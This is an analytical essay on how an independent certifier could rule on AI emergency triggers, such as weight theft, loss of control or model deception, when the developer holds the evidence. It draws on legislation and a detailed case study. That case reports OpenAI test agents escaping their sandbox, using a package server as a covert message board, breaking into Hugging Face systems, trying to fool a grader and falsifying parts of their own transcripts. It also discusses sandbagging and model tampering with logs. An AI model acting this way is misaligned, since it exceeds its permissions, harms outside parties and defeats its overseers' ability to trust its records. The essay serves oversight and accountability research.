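# Certifying an AI Emergency Trigger When the Developer Holds the Evidence

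## What a certifier must establish and who holds the evidence

An emergency trigger is a condition that several parties agree on in advance and that sets off a fixed response once someone confirms it has been met. Finance has used such triggers for decades. For example, a catastrophe bond may pay out when an earthquake above a stated magnitude strikes a stated region. Neither side controls the measurement, and both agree to accept a geological survey's reading as final, so they don't have to argue afterwards about whether the earthquake was bad enough.

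Triggers for artificial intelligence (AI) would work the same way. The condition might be the theft of a powerful AI model, or a model acting outside its developer's control. The response might be a pause in training or the withdrawal of a product. The certifier rules on whether the condition has occurred, and it has to be independent both of the developer (the company that trains or runs the system) and of anyone who wants that developer stopped. But most of the evidence a certifier would want to examine is on the developer's computers.

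### Whether any such trigger is in force

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal AI trigger with a neutral certifier in force. Such triggers are harder to rule out in private contracts, which companies seldom publish. Two federal arrangements are similar enough to be mistaken for such a trigger.

One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies undertake to maintain: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Officials from the administration's AI task force have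 since met the companies, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives December 31 as the deadline for the external auditor, with further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These auditors may handle the records a certifier would need, but they report to the board of the company they audit, and none of their findings triggers a fixed response.

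The other is a bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists it as introduced on July 23 and pending in committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of the bill's supporters was still pressing for a committee vote and for added language on containing models, prompted by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

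Under the US House of Representatives bill, each of the largest developers would retain a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to its records, staff and systems. If that organization determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who "may" then suspend or restrict the model. The decision would therefore rest with a member of the president's cabinet, and no restriction would be automatic. Even if Congress passed the bill unchanged, it would create a discretionary emergency power informed by expert warnings, which would be useful but isn't a trigger in the sense used here.

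### What each kind of record can prove

A certifier can use a few kinds of evidence, which prove different things. One is the transcript of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. The transcript records the agent's instructions, written reasoning, actions and their results during one run. It can establish a sequence of events in great detail. The written reasoning can also provide evidence of the agent's purpose, which is hard to get any other way. If an agent writes that it will avoid a certain command because a monitor would flag it, that passage is strong evidence of evasion. The absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence that the agent wasn't evading the monitor, because a model may not write down what drives its actions.

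Infrastructure and network logs record what the machines did, such as which account opened which file, which outside address a server contacted, and how much data left. They are valuable because they can contradict a transcript, but they rarely show who was using the account. A large transfer at three in the morning under a valid password could come from an engineer running a backup, an agent exceeding its task, or a thief.

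The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one moment. With the right checkpoint, a certifier can run the model again to see what it can do and what it tends to do. This can't prove what the model did on a particular day, and it proves nothing if the checkpoint is the wrong one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, use the term "abstraction error" for this kind of mistake, in which an audit is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. A developer keeps many checkpoints, internal research versions and customer-specific variants, so an auditor can approve the public product and miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. The same checkpoint can also behave differently if its instructions, filters or available tools change, so a certifier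 needs the settings from the day in question along with the weights.

Test results show what the developer had reason to know about a model before the event. Their weakness is that the developer chose which tests to run and which results to keep. Models can also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests and use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging.

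Internal messages and incident tickets are the best evidence of who knew what, and when. The US House of Representatives bill would give a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, and a time-stamped ticket could show when that was. Messages are weaker evidence of the technical facts, because an engineer who writes that the model got out may find another explanation hours later.

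Staff testimony is the least exact of these, and people who fear for their jobs slant their accounts. It is particularly useful for finding what is missing, because an engineer can mention a log that isn't on any list the company supplied. Interviews can also reveal how staff produce documents and what incentives affect what they write. Brundage and colleagues treat this information as a guide to how much an auditor should trust the other evidence.

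Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. Audits at the lower two levels take from a few weeks to many months, and they may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. The upper two levels aim to detect deliberate deception, but Brundage and colleagues judge them not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. An emergency certifier is in a worse position than these auditors because it expects a dispute and has only days to rule. Much of its work, including learning the company's systems, therefore has to happen before there is an event to certify.

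### Four sample triggers

The US House of Representatives bill would require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents." These serve well as sample triggers, though the bill attaches no automatic response to them. The incidents are unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model; and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

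| Sample trigger | Facts to establish | Records that would show them | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or tampering with them | Someone reached, changed or copied the weights without permission; the model is large enough for the bill to cover it (over 10^26 computing operations in training) | Storage access logs, outbound network logs, permission lists, earlier checkpoints for comparison, computing records | The developer; a cloud company, if the developer rents its machines; a customer, if the weights run in the customer's data center |
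| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Deaths, injuries or property loss on the required scale, from one incident; a material contribution by the model, in one of the three listed ways | Medical, police and insurance records for the harm; transcripts and account records for the model's part in it | Outside bodies for the harm; the developer, or a customer running the model, for the cause |
| Loss of control | The limits the developer had set; actions by the model beyond them; whether and when the developer could stop it | Transcripts, settings of the test environment, network logs, alerts, shutdown commands | The developer; the owners of any outside systems the model reached |
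| Deception of the developer by its model | Deceptive conduct aimed at controls or monitoring; no test designed to elicit it; a materially increased catastrophic risk | Transcripts with written reasoning, monitoring logs, dated test plans, the checkpoint itself | In most cases the developer alone |

Of the four trigger incidents, only a catastrophe leaves plentiful evidence outside the developer, and by the time hospitals and insurers can document it, a pause in training has lost most of its purpose. The other three make attractive triggers because they can occur before anyone is hurt, but the developer holds most or all of the evidence for them.

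Two of the definitions would also be hard for a certifier to apply, even with the best records. The US House of Representatives bill does not define "loss of control." Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and touches one outside server, and an engineer shuts it down four minutes later. One reader will call that a loss of control, while another will say the control worked. Logs cannot settle that disagreement, so the people who write a trigger have to define it beforehand in terms of events that a log can record, such as any connection to an address outside an approved list or any action after a shutdown command.

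The definition of a deception incident has a different gap. It excludes behavior in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", which is sensible, since researchers provoke deception in order to study it. But the developer runs the evaluations and writes their descriptions, so after an embarrassing episode it would have a strong reason to claim that the run was designed to elicit deception. The case then depends on what the test plan contained before the run began, and a certifier can rely on the plan only if somebody can show that it had not been edited afterwards.

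### Obtaining, authenticating, convincing

That last problem is authentication, which is easy to confuse with obtaining evidence and with convincing others. Obtaining evidence means getting the test plan at all, through a legal power, a contract or the developer's goodwill. Authenticating it means showing that it is what it is said to be. This requires both integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the record since it was made, and completeness, meaning that no relevant record is missing. Convincing others means getting them to accept the ruling even though they may never see the test plan, because it contains trade secrets or instructions for an attack. They may include rival companies, foreign governments and a public that has heard the developer deny everything.

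A method can accomplish one of these tasks without accomplishing the others. A court order can produce ten thousand pages from which the developer has removed the crucial forty. A hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint of a file published early, can later show that the file is unaltered, but it gives no one a right to read the file and provides no information about files that nobody fingerprinted. Supervised access, where examiners read the evidence on the developer's premises and take no copies away, may fully satisfy the examiners but leave everyone else relying on the examiners' word. Many proposals for verifying AI companies solve one of the three tasks well, so it helps to identify which one.

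### Who could corrupt the evidence

The company is the obvious party to suspect of distorting the evidence. Forgery is probably the smaller worry, since it takes several people and the forged records have to agree with many others. The company could more easily select what the certifier sees by supplying the logs of the well-behaved system, letting a routine deletion schedule run, or calling an incident a test. In each case, the surviving records are still genuine.

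The model itself might also tamper with the evidence, a risk with no close counterpart in older fields of auditing. An agent with broad permissions on the company's systems may be able to alter or delete the logs of its own run, and it produces its own written reasoning. The deception trigger presupposes a model that might mislead in these ways. A model could also distort evidence when summarizing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools could summarize material too sensitive for auditors to read directly. That is reasonable for ordinary confidential documents, but it would be unwise to let the developer's model, or a closely related one, write the summary in an inquiry into whether that model deceives people.

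A certifier must also consider whether an intruder caused the incident, because a theft and a loss of control may require quite different responses but look much the same in the first few hours of logs. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and they expect there are more cases the public doesn't know about. A thief who copies weights will usually try to erase the traces. A saboteur might instead plant traces, altering a model or running commands under an agent's account so that the model appears to have escaped control.

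All three can be involved in one case. A company can blame an intruder's tampering for gaps it made itself. The most useful records are therefore those none of the suspects could access, such as a cloud provider's traffic logs or the logs of an outside system on the receiving end.

### Two ways to be wrong

A certifier can err by certifying an event that never happened or by ruling that none happened when one did. The first error stops safe work, perhaps at enormous cost, and makes the next alarm easier to ignore. The second leaves the danger in place and adds an official statement that there is none.

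How sure a certifier should be depends on the relative harm of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the event occurred, *M* the harm from missing a real event and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Certifying has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). The threshold is 50 percent if the two errors are equally harmful, and it falls to 10 percent if a missed event would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these harms for most AI events, and people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about the ruling because they weigh the two errors differently.

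Developers and their investors gain from false clearances, as does any thief who wants a theft to go undetected. Rivals gain from false certifications, at least when the pause binds only the company concerned. Campaigners who want AI development halted regardless of the facts, and officials who want leverage over a company, may also gain from them. If the pause binds the whole industry, a developer that has fallen behind might welcome an emergency at its own company. A developer can make an emergency look less likely by withholding records, while a rival can make one look more likely by supplying tips. The US House of Representatives bill would let any member of the public file a confidential incident report, which would protect malicious competitors as well as frightened employees.

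The certifier may also have reasons to favor clearing a model. Under the US House of Representatives bill, verification organizations would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over losses that result when a catastrophic risk materializes, including losses that follow a false clearance. Read literally, the bill would not protect them from a developer's suit over a false alarm, because no risk would have materialized. The government could still revoke the license of an organization that approved an unsafe model, which gives organizations a reason to be cautious. But the developer chooses and retains the organization, so one that raises alarms readily may run short of clients well before it misses a danger.

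## A worked case: the outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the records of AI agents that had broken into another company's servers. They faced most of the difficulties a certifier would face, although they were not deciding whether an emergency trigger had been met and had no power to compel anything. Their report is unusually clear about which findings depend on what OpenAI told them.

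### The incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. To measure the models' full ability, the company switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

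Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for a way to cheat. The sandbox let them install software from an internal package server, and on July 8 they began leaving one another messages on that server. They also exploited its flaws to reach the internet. On July 10 an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used such credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 production workers (processes that handle users' datasets) and to download four private code repositories.

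Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring alert led OpenAI to discover agents attacking its internal systems. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that it had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' responsibility a week after the break-in ended, and partly from Hugging Face's records, so a trigger that relied on the developer to report itself would have started at least a week late.

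OpenAI had earlier warnings. By its account, around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a previous message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic took the server down, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on July 6 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, one day before the new message board appeared. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

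The 72-hour reporting clock in the US House of Representatives bill would have started on June 27, July 5 or July 20, depending on what particular employees understood at the time. Their tickets and messages could help show what they understood, but the outside inquiry did not cover those records.

### The terms of the inquiry

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which the three investigators worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on a two-day visit, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August.

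The agreement fixed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to their misconduct?

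OpenAI requested the seventh question. It's a fair question, and the investigators answered yes, because impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat. It is also the question most likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test. The inquiry covered nothing else, leaving out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well the company had investigated it.

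OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered, from June 26, when a model first gained administrator access to the package server, to July 13, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Those dates are sensible for an inquiry about Hugging Face, but an inquiry about loss of control would also need to cover July 19, when agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI describes that episode in its report, but no member of the outside team examined the records.

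METR took no payment for the work. The investigators did accept free computing credits and used about $400,000 of them, and OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute to 400 million. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to request datasets and wait for staff to retrieve them. They also could not query the model behind most of the attack, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a prudent precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that the investigators could study the model's behavior only through records.

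OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. Citing intellectual property, it limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Their private version had more than a hundred, and the public version paraphrases many of the rest. In return, the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Such a statement is useful because it lets outside investigators warn readers that something important is missing, even when they can't say what.

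OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the team was aware a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting anyone in. They write that these considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A certifier with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

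### How much of the record they saw

On the first visit, OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. The investigators asked for more, and by the end of the visit they had about 285 transcripts and a full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After piecing the fragments together, the investigators had more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

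OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked how much this search had missed by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to the transcript in which an agent had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the exercise on about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Although OpenAI had been trying to help, it estimated that the set contained only roughly 30 percent of agent activity.

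For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that came from either of the two models known to be involved and contained the address of the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, and with the earlier ones, some of which overlapped, the total came to about 1,300. The rule was simpler than the earlier selection, which depended on which signs of intrusion OpenAI's staff had thought to look for. An outsider can state the new rule in one sentence and ask someone to run the search again.

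The investigators then repeated their test with 100 messages. This time they identified the agent behind 99 of them and the exact action that produced 93. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Some transcripts broke off early, and others had lost stretches when an agent's virtual computer restarted, so the investigators estimated that they had captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

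This is good evidence of completeness, but only for what passed through the main board. The test starts from messages that survived there, so it can't reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting, or a message that someone deleted. The investigators found agents communicating elsewhere too, apparently on a much smaller scale. On July 19, agents again obtained administrator rights over the server that held the board, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, because the transcripts they read showed agents sometimes trying to delete messages but never succeeding, though they had no transcripts from July 19.

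The investigators had much less evidence from the first eleven days of the agreed period. They saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced on July 6, and none of the message board's contents from that time. OpenAI attested that no critical steps in the incident took place on the days missing from the record. OpenAI wrote in its report that it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline, so a certifier could have asked for that storage.

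Even the order of events took some work to establish. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times, hiding each in turn, and the median error was about 12 seconds. Where clock readings were scarce, the estimates could be off by hours, and the worst was off by about nine. A certifier who had to decide whether an agent acted before or after a shutdown command might need more precise times.

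Working only at OpenAI's offices also limited what the investigators could verify. According to several footnotes, they added some anecdotes after leaving the premises and could not go back to check them. In one case, they couldn't confirm that an agent had carried out the experiment it was planning.

### Falsified records and an unreliable reader

About 7 percent of the transcripts contained action records that the agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification, and they discovered it only on the third visit. Anyone ruling on the evidence from the two days originally planned would have treated every transcript as accurate.

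OpenAI's report, published on August 26, the same day as the investigators' report, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The claim and the falsified entries could both be true if the graders and monitors read a different set of logs, but the investigators guess that a grading model would have read transcripts like the ones they had. Neither report addresses the discrepancy. A certifier would need to know which log is authoritative before relying on any of them.

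Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and the investigators had only six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. They judged that the work would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI help. Instances of the same model, with safeguards off, made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The previous section warned against this arrangement, but it can easily come about, as it did here.

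The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and some of it was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying to them, but they say they are not confident they would have noticed. The resulting counts, such as the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, are best read as good estimates.

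The agents' motives are even less certain. OpenAI says they were cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks. The investigators concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They used an analysis agent to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled about 60 percent as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The difference in motive would matter little to a trigger for loss of control but a good deal to a trigger for deception, because stealing answers is a different kind of misconduct from fooling the scorer.

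### Hugging Face's own logs

Only one body of evidence in the case was outside OpenAI's control from the start. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from July 16, draws on a log of more than 17,000 events on the company's own systems. From that log, Hugging Face worked out how the intruders got in, which credentials they touched, and how they spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It also concluded that the intruders were a swarm of AI agents, apparently using software built for security research. Hugging Face published these findings four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

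Hugging Face could not tell from its log whose agents were on its servers or why they were there. It considered two possibilities, a jailbroken commercial model and an open-weight model without safeguards. Most of the agents were in fact instances of an unreleased research model inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's servers recorded the agents' commands, but the reasoning behind them was in transcripts at OpenAI.

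The two bodies of evidence agree where they overlap. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruders on July 13, and the transcripts show agents discovering that day that their credentials no longer worked. OpenAI would have had great difficulty inventing over a thousand enormous transcripts that fit both the message board and another company's logs. This agreement is stronger evidence against wholesale forgery than OpenAI's assurance that it gave the investigators unredacted files. It is much weaker evidence against omissions, because OpenAI could leave out a transcript without contradicting the other records.

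Hugging Face's later account is more detailed but less independent. In late July the company published a long technical timeline, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). Working together was probably the quickest way to get the facts right, but it means that points on which the timeline agrees with OpenAI's report are weaker evidence for a certifier than points already in the July 16 disclosure. Hugging Face also had its own interests, since a company that has lost data would like the attacker to look formidable and the damage to look contained.

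Hugging Face had one advantage over the investigators in how it analyzed its evidence. Commercial models refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A certifier could do something similar on a developer's premises, using a model that had no part in the incident to analyze the sensitive records without moving them.

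### What a certifier could have ruled

Wijk and colleagues call OpenAI very forthcoming, thank its staff for their time during an unusually busy period, and say that the exercise sets an excellent precedent. OpenAI deserves much of this praise. It let outsiders into a live investigation, and when they reported that their data was incomplete, it helped measure the gap and then filled most of it.

Outside readers had less to work with. When Hugging Face released its 23-page timeline, Fortune noted that OpenAI's contribution that day was a seven-point update to an earlier post. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, complained that readers were still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had left the sandbox. In August, OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison pieced together a chronology from the video but was unsure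 at one point whether "training run" meant training or only a test. The full report answered many such questions later that month, but the answers still came from OpenAI.

On this evidence, a certifier could have ruled that OpenAI lost control of its agents, provided the trigger defined loss of control. One possible definition from the previous section would have worked well here: any connection to an address outside an approved list. OpenAI dates the agents' first successful contact with the outside internet after the server's replacement to July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. It dates an earlier escape through the same package server to May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in. A trigger using that definition could have fired before anyone outside was hurt, if the certifier had been receiving the logs.

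A definition that depended on whether the developer could stop its agents would have been harder to apply. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some external process killed them, but they don't know what it was, and OpenAI's report doesn't explain the shutdown. It would count as control only if it was a deliberate intervention, but it could also have been a technical fault or a routine limit on running time.

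The deception trigger is more doubtful. The agents plainly tried to mislead an automated grader that they expected to read their transcripts, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched such a grader on. There was little sign that the agents tried to fool human reviewers at OpenAI. The company could also argue that the episode took place inside a test, and the US House of Representatives bill excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. That argument looks weak to me because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, but a certifier would need the original test plan to reject it with confidence.

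The table below applies a certifier's standard to the main claims. A claim is "established" if evidence outside OpenAI's control supports it, or if the investigators confirmed it in records whose coverage they had tested.

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13 | Established | Hugging Face's logs and the transcripts agree |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | Established | Transcripts, matching credentials, and an OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's investigation |
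| About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | Established as estimates | Nearly complete transcripts, though one of the models involved did most of the counting |
| Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts | Established; the true extent may be greater | Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 cases |
| OpenAI supplied the transcripts without redactions | OpenAI's word | The investigators noticed no sign of redaction |
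| Nothing critical to the incident happened between June 26 and July 6, beyond what OpenAI disclosed | OpenAI's word | The investigators saw one transcript from before July 6 |
| No falsification that OpenAI observed reached the logs its graders and monitors see | OpenAI's word, and doubtful | Falsified entries appear in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied |
| The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | OpenAI's word | The investigators had no access to the model |
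| The incident had no effect on OpenAI's customer data | OpenAI's word | The extent of the security breach was out of scope |
| OpenAI's current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in | OpenAI's word | OpenAI reports this without outside confirmation |
| The agents attacked no outside targets unconnected with Hugging Face | Not examined | Out of scope |
| The model would not have done worse in other circumstances | Not examined | Out of scope, and the investigators could not run the model |

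## Preserving records and placing copies in escrow

Several findings in the OpenAI inquiry depended on the company's word because the investigators had no records from the days in question or could not run the model behind most of the attack. A certifier can avoid some of these gaps if the developer starts keeping the right records before anyone expects a dispute, and can avoid more if someone else holds copies.

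### What to keep, and from when

Transcripts are the most important records to preserve because nobody can recreate them. A model usually picks each word partly at random, and small differences in the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic can make two runs of the same checkpoint produce different text.

The developer should keep the checkpoint and its settings, the software that ran the model, the value that controlled randomness, and a record of the agent's permissions. At OpenAI, a disk copy from the package server that the agents exploited was about as valuable for evidence as the weights.

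| Record | Routine copy | Extra copy after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and monitoring alerts | Every agent run, with a time for each action | Runs of the same model elsewhere in the company |
| Network, account and storage logs | A copy on machines that agents cannot reach | The full disk of every server the agents touched, before anyone rebuilds it |
| Checkpoints | Each one that staff or agents put to use | All others from the same training run |
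| Software and settings | A dated version at every change | The whole setup as it was running |
| Test plans | The final text, before the run starts | Drafts and later edits |
| Staff messages | Work accounts of safety, security and on-call staff | Other accounts and phones that staff used for the incident |

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to enforce, because engineers dealing with an emergency at night will use whatever app is open. Since 2021, US financial regulators have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms that kept no copies of business messages their staff sent on WhatsApp and similar apps.

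Routine copies must be kept longer than an incident is likely to go unnoticed. OpenAI dates an early escape by its agents to around May 26 and its discovery of the Hugging Face break-in to July 20, about 55 days later. The company normally deletes the logs of business customers' requests after 30 days. If it had treated its own agents' records the same way, it would have deleted the evidence of the May escape around June 25, about two days before the next warning. A year seems a more sensible minimum than a month.

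Storage is cheap enough to allow this, at least for internal agents. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry ran to five million tokens, at about four bytes a token, together they would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Consumer chats are a much larger collection and raise privacy problems that internal test runs mostly don't.

Before any alarm, someone also has to check that the logging works. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give this job to internal auditors, who work inside the company but report to its board. According to the paper, these checks stay valid longer than model tests because logging and access controls change more slowly than models. An internal auditor isn't independent enough to certify a trigger, but could have noticed in June that OpenAI's transcripts lacked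 timestamps for individual actions.

### What current law requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. It requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes, but must keep the full text for five years.

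New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, developers must justify any redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years, and California's requirements for these documents are identical. New York's original version was stricter. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that it would have required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as a model was in use plus five years, along with detailed records of testing. The legislature repealed that version before it took effect and passed one closer to California's.

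The European Union's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed, is more useful to a certifier. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that signatories must track and document serious incidents and keep the documentation for at least five years. Their reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. A company can hardly write such a report without consulting its logs, but the final version isn't due until 60 days after the incident is resolved.

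These duties mostly cover documents that people write. A developer could keep every safety framework and incident report for five years and still delete the transcripts, network logs and checkpoint. The duty to document an incident also begins only when somebody recognizes one, and by then routine deletion may have removed the records of how it began.

The definitions leave another gap. As Kodama and Chen summarize it, California's reporting rule covers loss of control and unauthorized access to weights only if they cause death or injury. OpenAI's agents broke into another company without physically hurting anyone, so that incident would not meet the condition. The EU Code does include serious cybersecurity breaches, with a report due in five days, so it comes closer to the events a trigger would need to catch early. A trigger agreement should therefore set out its own retention duties rather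 than rely on existing law.

### A legal hold in practice

When a dispute is under way or plainly coming, each side is expected under US law to suspend routine deletion of relevant records. Lawyers call this a legal hold. The best-known example in AI, from a copyright case, shows how long a hold can take to arrange when the parties haven't agreed on one beforehand.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT, and other news organizations brought similar suits. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, and the evidence was in OpenAI's logs of users' conversations. In January 2025 the news organizations asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI keep all of these logs. She refused, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said it would.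 On May 13, Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

The order came more than sixteen months after the lawsuit began, and it applied only from that day forward.

In a formal objection, OpenAI (2025) called the order sweeping and unprecedented and argued that nothing in the record justified overriding the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people. Most of them had no connection to the case, and OpenAI had promised to remove their deleted chats within 30 days. The company complied under protest and, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), stored the data separately, where only a small legal and security team could open it.

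District Judge Sidney Stein declined to narrow the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This is weak support for keeping everyone's chats, since people delete them for many innocent reasons. But the worry about deliberate deletion is sound, and it is stronger for an AI trigger, because a thief or a misbehaving agent is much more likely than an ordinary user to delete the records that matter.

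The two sides later agreed to end the hold as of September 26, 2025, about four and a half months after it began. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep future logs from accounts linked to websites the news organizations had named. This narrower hold would have been far easier to defend from the start, but the plaintiffs needed time to work out which accounts to name.

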